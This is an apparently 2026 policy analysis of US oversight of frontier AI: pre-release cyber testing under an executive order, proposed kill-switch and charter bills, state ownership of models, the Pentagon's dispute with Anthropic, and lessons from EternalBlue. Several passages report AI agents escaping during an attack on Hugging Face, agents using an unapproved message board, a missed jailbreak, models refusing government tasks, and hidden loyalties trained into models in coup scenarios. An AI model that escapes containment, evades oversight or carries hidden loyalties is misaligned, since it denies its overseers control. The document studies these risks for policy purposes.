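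Open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber skills, and the two-week delay is 7% to 11% of that time. If defenders fix half of the known flaws every three months, they fix about a tenth in two weeks. The delay may have been more useful for catching problems with the safeguards while there were few users.

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been completed by its deadline but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff went through it with companies, and three sources said the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. The companies at the review included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: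 White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it does not seem to have appeared since. The public therefore cannot read the "use" and "nondisclosure" rules that the order promises.

### Is a month long enough?

Thirty days is enough to run tests that already exist. GPT-6 Astra typically solved AISI's hardest simulation in under two days, so a team could repeat such a test many times in that period. Building a new test takes months, as building that simulation did. Agencies would need to have harder tests ready before a model arrived, or they would learn only that its abilities exceeded what their tests could measure.

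A model's safeguards are harder to test than its abilities, because testers must anticipate what thousands of users will try. Thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's launch missed a jailbreak that Amazon reported two days after the launch. Another month of testing might have found it, but no fixed period can rule out others. Early access works better as a first inspection, combined with a way to report and fix problems that people find later.

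The month also leaves more flaws unrepaired if it delays the companies that repair software. Suppose again that defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws, fix half of those remaining every three months, and will face attackers with an equivalent model four months from now. If they start at once, about 4,000 flaws will remain when the attackers get their model. If they wait a month for the government to finish, about 5,000 will remain. Under the 90-day draft, about 7,900 would have remained.

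This example probably overstates the harm the order does. A developer can let officials test a model while finishing its own checks, so that partners lose little or no time. Officials could also spend the month finding and reporting flaws in widely used software. The calculation is a good reason to treat 30 days as a maximum, and to give important maintainers access earlier when the tests go well.

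The order ties access to a planned release, which leaves a more serious gap for models that a developer does not plan to release. Most of the activity in the July attack on Hugging Face came from an internal research model. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, but if no release is planned, there is no date from which to count the 30 days.

The government later addressed this gap with advice. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. They include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that AI agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. The guidance is sensible, but a developer that follows it still decides for itself when something has gone wrong.

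### Contesting a secret test

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on tasks they had seen, and some tasks might reveal flaws that nobody has fixed. These reasons apply less strongly to the threshold. De Mooy points out that the American government has long published clear limits in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys or the speed of processors, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests that officials could also publish the cyber abilities that lead to a review.

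A developer that disagrees with the NSA currently has few ways to challenge it. Agencies share their assessments "as appropriate", and the order provides no appeal and creates no rights enforceable in court. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, argues that the secret benchmark acts as a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. Developers may legally ignore the designation, but Constantin's objection becomes stronger if officials treat the designation as grounds for using other powers.

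Some critics would prefer a civilian tester. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes Dean Ball, a strategist now at OpenAI, who warned that classified testing might become a permit system in practice. He thought mostly unclassified tests by CAISI would avoid this. OpenAI's policy blueprint asked for mandatory CAISI tests of the most capable models but did not want CAISI to approve or block those models. In June, the administration instead issued a directive that curbed CAISI, which had told the public what it learned about models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

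The UK's AISI shows that a government tester can withhold dangerous details and still publish its conclusions. AISI also needs developers to agree before it can access models ahead of release, and it could not have stopped the launch of GPT-6 Astra. But it published enough about its test for Haigh, of the NCSC, to explain why the results might not apply to a well-defended company. The NSA's results can't be publicly scrutinized in this way because they are classified.

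The British arrangement also has weaknesses. A developer can withdraw its cooperation, and AISI's incident in July shows that giving another laboratory access to a model creates another place from which the model's agents can escape.

### When refusing is risky

Whether the framework is voluntary in practice depends on what a developer expects to happen if it refuses. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the export controls that Commerce soon used against Anthropic. Given that and Kessler's warning about companies that decline to share their models, a developer could reasonably conclude that refusing might lead to a binding demand.

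*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that in spring 2026, before the order, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing partners and the government. The doubt about computing power suggests that the government was concerned about its own access as well as about attackers. Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order.

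The industry's public response was mostly favourable. Victoria Espinel, head of the trade group Business Software Alliance, welcomed "a voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each called the order an important step. These companies depend on the government's goodwill, so their praise is weak evidence that they feel free to refuse. But OpenAI also asked for mandatory testing, which the order did not require, so fear of officials cannot fully explain its support. The Decoder suspects a mix of real safety concerns and commercial interest.

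The best evidence that the framework is voluntary would be a developer that declined to take part, released its model and faced no retaliation. It would also help if the framework included a promise that Commerce would not treat refusal as a reason for export controls, but the public cannot see whether it does.

### Which companies gain

A security firm chosen as a trusted partner can use a new model before its competitors do, which lets it build products around the model and find flaws that they miss. The order, according to Mondaq, has no criteria for selecting these partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Tom's Hardware that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using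 its technology, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label.

Established developers also have an advantage over new ones. They have seen the framework, they know the officials, and they can spare staff to support a month of testing. A startup with an unusually capable model may not know that it is near the threshold until the government contacts it. Most small developers face no burden, however, because their models are far from the frontier. The Decoder's concern that large, well-funded companies would benefit applies more to the mandatory reviews that OpenAI proposed. Such reviews might also restrict cheap Chinese open-weight models or shut them out of the American market.

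Early access could also help organisations that a developer would overlook. Anthropic began Glasswing mostly with large companies, while the order mentions rural hospitals and local utilities. The government could show that it had served such organisations by publishing its criteria for choosing partners at the start and the list of partners a few months later. Publishing these would not reveal how the benchmark works.

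### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next arrangement was the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls that six companies signed on 29 September. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by 31 December each would set up a monitoring team and appoint an outside auditor to check the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

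The Accord covers part of what the June order leaves out, because its controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, including before release. It gives the government no power over any model. Each company hires its own auditor, and the published commitments do not include publishing the auditor's findings. An auditor that could report serious problems directly to officials would be a better check.

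The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October under Jay Clayton, is due to report around 1 February 2027. That is just after the companies' last deadline, so the force could recommend keeping the voluntary system or replacing it with legal duties. Until then, export law is still the government's strongest means of controlling releases.

### Examiners, shutdown orders and charters

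Congress may not wait for the Force. Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several competing plans for AI legislation. The plans differ mainly in how easily the government could stop a model.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a narrow power to block. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security a faster power (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal goes furthest. It would require every AI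 company to hold a charter, a renewable permission to operate modelled on the oversight of national banks (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

| Measure | When it applies | What the government could do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A model passes the classified cyber threshold and its developer agrees to take part | Test the model for up to 30 days and help choose the first partners | The NSA director on whether a model is covered; the developer on its release |
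| Anthropic's draft bill | A cyberattack, biological weapon or escaped model could soon kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion | Block the model's release or use | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident involves a large commercial system, outside structured testing | Order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defiance | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
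| National AI Charter Act | A company wants to operate, or to release a high-risk system | Refuse the charter or the release | Congress for charters of companies worth $1 billion or more; a new authority for smaller ones |

A fourth legislative proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline. Its bipartisan sponsors want safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They also promise due process, but its value will depend on how quickly a developer can get a hearing.

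Anthropic's draft would fix much of what was wrong with the June order against the company's models. Commerce would have to show a judge its evidence, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection, and it proposes a high threshold for suspension. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A judge could act on a foreseeable risk before the harm occurred, but officials who had only a worrying jailbreak, as in June, would probably fail to persuade the judge.

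The Kill Switch Act would be quicker and would reach more incidents, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model, even though Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

Resident examiners could help oversee internal models. American bank supervisors have long assigned examiners permanently to the largest banks, where they can see problems develop instead of waiting for a report. An examiner with similar access to an AI developer might have asked in May why agents were using an unapproved message board. The developer would keep its weights and its right to release models, but lose much of its privacy. The examiners would need to understand the research and not hope to be hired by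 the company they inspect.

Jayapal's charters would take much more from owners. Companies could own AI models or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and they would need a new charter every ten years. Their boards would include union and public-interest representatives, and they would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would have to split up.

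Much of the security gain would come from the tests before release, which Congress could require without dividing companies or changing their boards. The other conditions are aimed at market power, workers' interests and accountability. Shareholders would still own the model and its profits, but a company that failed to renew its charter could not legally operate the model.

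## Government ownership of frontier AI: proposals, powers and the record of state custody

Public ownership would go further than any of these bills. A government that owned a developer, or ran the project that built a model, could hold the model's weights, decide who could use it and set its safeguards without a company's consent. People have proposed this for different reasons, and only some of the proposals would make a model harder to steal or misuse.

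### Proposals made for security

The best-known proposal is "The Project", a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from foreign intelligence services, and that none should control it. He expected the US government to step in by about 2027 or 2028, without necessarily seizing anything. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* describes his plan as a voluntary consortium of AI developers and cloud companies, organised by Washington. Aschenbrenner compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with contractors such as Boeing, and imagined the core researchers moving to a secure site. Investors might keep their shares, but the companies would no longer control the weights or decide whether to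 release them.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all intellectual work. It wanted the US to reach AGI before China, and proposed long-term contracts for private AI and cloud companies and priority for their supplies. It did not ask the state to take over the weights. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading, because the US Army ran that project, which built the first atomic bombs, on government-owned sites, whereas the commission's plan relied on private companies.

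The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to seize AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich owners should not control. He also worries about jobs, freedom and the owners' wealth. Some readers thought he wanted the state to pay generously, as France did when it nationalised companies in the 1980s, but Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners "should get nothing". His concerns call for different remedies, since perfectly protecting the models from theft would not change jobs or wealth.

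Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who would lose control under government ownership, said in 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. He did not think this likely on the current path.

### Public stakes and the control they bring

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a public fund. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile account in a libertarian magazine, the government would also get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it thought bad for citizens. Sanders's argument is mainly economic. He says the companies built AI from everyone's writing, art and research, so the public should own part of it. But public directors could also delay a dangerous release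 or demand better protection for the weights. Half the shares might not be enough to control a company where other shares carry special rights to appoint directors.

President Trump's interest in AI stakes is also mainly economic. In June he said that the stakes "could be given to the American public", according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that the president was still saying only that he might take stakes. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes mild versions, such as non-voting shares whose returns go into a public fund. These would earn the state money but give it no say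 over a model.

The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has. In 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It took only a single "golden share" in the steelmaker US Steel, but that share carries a veto over certain decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute writes that the administration has used it to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A golden share that gave the government a veto over an AI developer's model releases and storage of weights would therefore do more for security than a much larger ordinary stake.

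Ownership also gives the government a reason to want more sales. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the value of the government's Intel stake fell from as much as $61 billion to about $41 billion within weeks. If the Treasury had held a similar stake in Anthropic in June 2026, the order against Fable 5 might have cost it billions. Officials might then hesitate to act against their own company and act faster against its competitors.

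### Purchase, production orders and seizure

The simplest way for the government to take ownership is to buy a company, but frontier developers have become very expensive. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Half the company would cost about $750 billion at that price, before the premium that buyers usually pay for control. Congress would have to provide the money, and federal law requires specific legal authority before an agency can acquire a corporation to act as part of the government. A majority owner could direct the company to move its weights to a government site, but could not stop its researchers from resigning.

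Emergency production powers are quicker to use and transfer much less to the government. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others, and to allocate materials and services for national defence. The company keeps its property and is paid for its work. Ackerman names the act as the "lever" for the confiscation he proposes, but its original powers to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The government could probably use the act to demand computing time or priority access to an existing model. It is less clear that the government could demand a different model, because the rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a developer could argue that a version without its safeguards is a new product.

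The state can also take property without the owner's agreement. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows this for public use if the government pays "just compensation", normally the market price. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under this clause, so taking a copy of the weights would probably require payment even if the company kept the original. Setting the price would be hard because weights that a government can copy and use in secret lose much of their value to everyone else.

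A president cannot rely on an emergency alone to take over private companies. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. A statute did authorize the government to run the railways from 1917 to 1920, and it compensated the owners and then returned the lines. Similar temporary control might suit an AI model whose lead over its rivals lasts only months.

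| Route | What the state gets | What stays with others | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stake without votes | Income | All control of the model | Legal authority for the deal |
| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions | Daily control and most of the income | The company's agreement, or a law |
| Majority purchase | Control of the board, and through it the weights | Minority shares; staff who choose to leave | Price, and approval by Congress |
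| Defense Production Act order | Priority for its orders | Ownership, weights and other business where capacity allows | Whether the act covers altered safeguards |
| Compensated taking | Whatever property the law names, such as the weights | Skills and knowledge of the staff | A statute, and the price |
| Tax paid in shares | A large holding, with votes if the law says so | The remaining shares | A vote in Congress and a probable court challenge |

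None of these routes reaches a developer abroad, and none of them recovers weights that are already public.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to change the permitted uses of a model it did not own. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier developer on its classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and six months later demanded that it be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

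Amodei (2026) explained the two refusals in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He considered mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democracy, even where the law did not yet forbid it. He said current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, but he did not rule out fully autonomous weapons permanently and had offered to work with the department on improving reliability.

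Amodei told CBS News that the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise it would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. But the two can be reconciled, because a department that depends on a model has more reason to fear that the model will refuse a task.

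Anthropic did not give in, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that it was a supply-chain risk. The department ordered the company's products removed from military systems within 180 days. The ban also covers contractors, but Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic read the letter it received as applying only to work done directly under the department's contracts.

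Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under the first, because that law concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by trying to make "a public example" of the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the second law, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive.

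MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The court had some evidence for this, since Claude had refused tasks from government users, and Anthropic and the government had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military's version after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

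In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that any contractor might now have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being called a threat to national security. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. On the majority's reading, this ordinary power could make the company a risk too.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

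Michael's complaint is reasonable as far as it concerns reliability, because soldiers need to know before an operation what a system will do. A fixed copy of the model, with tested behaviour and no updates without the department's consent, would largely meet this need without government ownership. It would not settle whether the state may use a model to watch its own citizens.

Ownership would change the outcome on that question. Anthropic could refuse the government's demand, explain why in public and sue, and two courts examined the government's reasons. If the state had owned the model, it could have issued the same demand as a classified instruction to employees, who could have obeyed or resigned. Supporters of state control consider this proper, because voters elect the government and not Anthropic's board. That argument holds only if the legislature and courts can find out what officials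 are doing with the model.

### The security argument, step by step

The first argument for state custody is that governments already have classified sites with guarded entrances, isolated networks and rooms that are hard to eavesdrop on. Developers would need similar facilities to reach RAND's two highest security levels.

Governments can investigate employees' finances, foreign contacts and past conduct more thoroughly than an employer can, and can prosecute leaks as crimes against national security. Unlike companies, they also have counter-intelligence agencies that know which foreign services are trying to recruit staff or enter the network. A government that owned the models could act on a secret warning without first deciding how much to tell a private company.

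The fourth step is to replace several targets with one. Suppose five companies each hold a frontier model, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing it to a foreign state in a given year. The chance that at least one loses its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 41%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the comparison favours the single project because it leaves out two differences. Foreign services would concentrate on the single project, and it might hold a better model than any of the five companies would have had.

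A state project would not need revenue from customers to fund its next training run, so it could keep its best model off the internet. Strangers would then have no public accounts through which to jailbreak the model, and no easy way to distil it. But states compete as companies do, and the commission that called for a Manhattan-style programme wanted to win a race with China. A state project under that pressure could also cut corners in its tests.

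Even if the state guarded its models perfectly, attackers could wait for open models to catch up, unless the state also limited what everyone else may train and publish. Meanwhile, software companies and hospitals would depend on officials to find the flaws in their software or to lend them the model. The state would have to run its own version of Glasswing and would face the same shortage of people to fix the flaws.

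### EternalBlue

Intelligence agencies have many of the protections that the argument relies on, and they have still lost dangerous software. EternalBlue, a hacking tool that experts widely attribute to the NSA, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker take over a machine across a network without a password. According to the Washington Post, the agency used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft.

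Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. The public still does not know who they were or how they got it.

On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British health department later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage reached $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

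NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread using stolen passwords, EternalBlue and a related tool. It made data unrecoverable at companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion and blamed the Russian military. EternalBlue caused only part of that damage, because NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to reach patched machines.

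The patch had been available for 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. The NSA's late warning still helped, because many organisations had installed the patch by the time of the attacks. A warning five years earlier would have helped far more, though the NSA would have lost a valuable source of intelligence.

Since 2010 the US government has had a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws or keep them secret. It is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and its current charter was published in November 2017. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board of representatives from intelligence, defence and civilian departments. The board weighs the danger to users against the flaw's value for espionage or police work, and also considers the effects on business and foreign relations. The charter favours disclosure and requires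 the board to review each year any flaw it keeps secret. It allows exceptions, for example when an agreement with a foreign partner forbids disclosure. The NSA provides the secretariat.

This procedure was designed for flaws found by human researchers. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws under it in fiscal year 2023, whereas Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 in four months. A state that owned a similar model could not hold a meeting about each flaw. It would need a general rule, such as reporting every flaw in common software unless officials justify an exception within a few days. Without such a rule, the easiest course would be to keep a growing number of flaws secret.

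US agencies have lost other secrets besides EternalBlue. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken classified material home for two decades, and prosecutors said they had seized about 50 terabytes. In 2017 WikiLeaks published hacking tools that a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, had stolen. A CIA review found that he had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The agency acknowledged that it might never have noticed the theft if Schulte had quietly given the material to another state. The Manhattan Project also had spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design he had helped to pass on.

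These cases are a biased sample, because agencies' successes at keeping secrets go unreported. They still show that clearances and guarded buildings often fail against a trusted insider, which is also the threat companies find hardest to counter.

### How far weights resemble a hacking tool

Model weights and hacking tools are both files, so a thief can copy them perfectly and nobody can recall the copies. In both cases, some staff need access to do their jobs, the owner may not notice the theft, and much of the harm falls on people who never knew the file existed.

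Model weights are harder to steal because the files are large. A tool like EternalBlue fits on any memory stick and runs on an ordinary computer, unlike a model as large as Kimi K3. But the upper estimate of what Schulte took is about twelve times the size of K3, and Martin had more than that at home. File size protects weights only where the network limits outgoing data and guards check what people carry out.

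Weights are also less exposed than hacking tools, because a model can stay on one site while only its answers leave. To use a hacking tool, an agency has to send it into someone else's network, where the victim may capture it. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese group had used tools related to the NSA's about a year before the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools, and suggested that the group might have rebuilt them after seeing the NSA use them in an attack.

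A leaked model would also be worse than EternalBlue because no patch could stop it from searching for new flaws, whereas Microsoft's one patch for the flaw behind EternalBlue protected everyone who installed it. But the model's advantage would fade within months as other models caught up, while EternalBlue had stayed useful for years.

The closest equivalent to EternalBlue would be the exploits that a state produced with its model. These would be small files, and officers in several agencies could lose them because they would have access to them. Even if a government guarded the weights perfectly, it could repeat the events of 2017 on a larger scale by using the model to stockpile flaws in secret. Custody would be much safer if the agency that held the model had to repair the flaws it found and a separate agency ran offensive operations.

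### Foreign researchers, private money and political control

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that a state project could match the companies. He writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers, and he asks whether a project modelled on the Manhattan Project could employ them. If it could not, some would take their knowledge to competitors abroad, which would harm security as well as innovation.

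Supporters can answer that wartime America hired refugees for its most secret work, and that few people need direct access to the weights. A project could clear selected foreigners and let others work through software that prevents copying. This would reduce the loss but not remove it, because clearance takes time, some researchers would refuse the conditions, and the case of Fuchs gives officials reason to hesitate before granting clearances generously.

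Ball's second point is that data centres may need hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions, and he doubts that taxpayers would accept the bill. Private investors have been willing to pay, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing alone. Aschenbrenner's consortium would keep such investors if they expected a return from a model that the government might not let them sell. Seizure without compensation would deter them, because an investor who expected to lose half of their shares would pay at most half as much for new ones, and one who expected to lose them all would pay nothing.

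Ball also argues that AI has to spread quickly through the economy to be worth having. A state could address much of this objection by keeping only the strongest cyber models and leaving the rest to companies. But general models keep getting better at cyber work, so a fixed skill threshold would bring more of the market under state control each year. Ball would rather have private auditors check the companies' claims and the government run specialised tests.

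Thierer objects to partial stakes as well as full ownership. He argues that officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and that companies would learn to please officials instead of customers. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares and protected the airlines from competition until reformers abolished it. His US Steel example is more relevant here, because the administration had presented that deal as a matter of national security and then used its share to keep a plant open.

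David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears a "Central Government AI" with great power over information and behaviour. A state that owned the most widely used model could influence its answers about elections or wars, and even a small stake would give officials a private way to request such influence. Sacks nevertheless defended the June order against Anthropic, so he evidently distinguishes an emergency restriction from permanent ownership. The distinction is sound if the emergency ends and someone outside the government can verify that it was real.

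These objections apply most strongly to state ownership of whole companies. They are weaker if the state buys one dangerous model at market price, guards it and leaves the developer free to build others. But this would also provide less security, because the developer's staff would still know how to make the model again.

### Power in the hands of a few officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes a danger that better security would not reduce. People who seize power usually need help from many others, including soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom may refuse. Advanced AI could do much of that work, so whoever controlled it would need fewer people to cooperate.

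The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that others later trust with important work. Or a small group could have exclusive use of abilities such as hacking, planning and weapons design. State custody of a frontier cyber model would create something close to the third situation. A president whose staff alone could break into the networks of the army, the opposition and the press would have an advantage that written law could not offset.

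The report acknowledges that company executives could attempt the same. But several companies now have comparable models, and none commands an army. Merging the companies into one state project would remove the rivals that could detect or resist abuse. In *Locked Down*, Leicht adds that state control might last, because a government could use its AI to watch for competing projects and monitor the chips they need. He thinks states will take more control of frontier AI whatever critics say, so he wants to divide the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outsiders.

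Some protections against misuse are practical. The project could require two agencies to approve removing a safeguard or using the model inside the country, and keep a log that neither agency could erase. A congressional committee could have its own technical staff at the site. Independent testers could check the model for hidden loyalties and compare it with one from another developer. Each protection gives more people access to the project, though, which makes theft somewhat easier. There is good reason to accept that risk when the project could be turned against its own country.

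### Joint custody by several states

Ownership by a group of states would address the fear that one government will misuse the model. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on such work elsewhere, guard the project closely and share the benefits. Companies could keep building narrower systems.

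MAGIC is the only proposal here that would deal directly with the open-weight lag, because it would ban everyone else from training an equivalent model. The ban therefore matters at least as much as the consortium. Members would have to monitor large data centres everywhere and agree on what to do about a country that refused. If China stayed out, its developers could keep publishing models while the members' companies had to stop. If it joined, American officials would have to share control of a powerful cyber weapon with the state they most fear will steal it.

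Intelsat offers a more modest model, which Forethought has examined as a precedent for AI. Eleven countries joined the satellite consortium in 1964 because only the United States could build a satellite system soon, and they did not want to depend on a purely American one. Members held shares and votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The American share began at about 61% and fell as more countries joined. Important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least another 12.5% of the votes. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, had a worldwide network by 1969, and became a private company in 2001.

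An AI consortium like this could start with a few allies and would not need a worldwide ban. It would have protected them in June 2026, when a letter from the US government cut off every foreign user overnight. Voting rules could prevent the United States from turning the model against a member or withdrawing it without other members' agreement. The arrangement worked for satellites partly because the United States offered its partners something they could not soon build themselves, in return for money and a market. The United States could make a similar offer while it leads in AI, but it would have less to offer later. If it expects to keep its lead, it also has less reason to make the offer now.

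Intelsat's members wanted as many people as possible to use the satellites, so secrecy mattered little, but a model's weights have to be kept secret. If several states owned a model jointly, each would bring its own staff, laws and intelligence service, and each of these would give a thief another way in. Members could divide the encryption keys so that no single government could unlock the weights, making it harder to steal them or for one member to misuse them. But the weights have to be decrypted somewhere when the model runs, and the country that hosts the machines could try to seize the machines. Using several sites would reduce that risk but create more places to guard.

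Decisions would also be slower. A consortium that needed several governments' consent to stop a model would have handled the July attack on Hugging Face badly, because agents moved from machine to machine over a few days. It would have to let its technical staff shut a model down immediately and require a vote only to restart it. Rival blocs could also form, as they did in satellite communications, where the Soviet Union and its allies stayed out of Intelsat and founded their own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Rivalry between AI consortia would be more dangerous than rivalry between satellite networks because each consortium would have reason to hurry.
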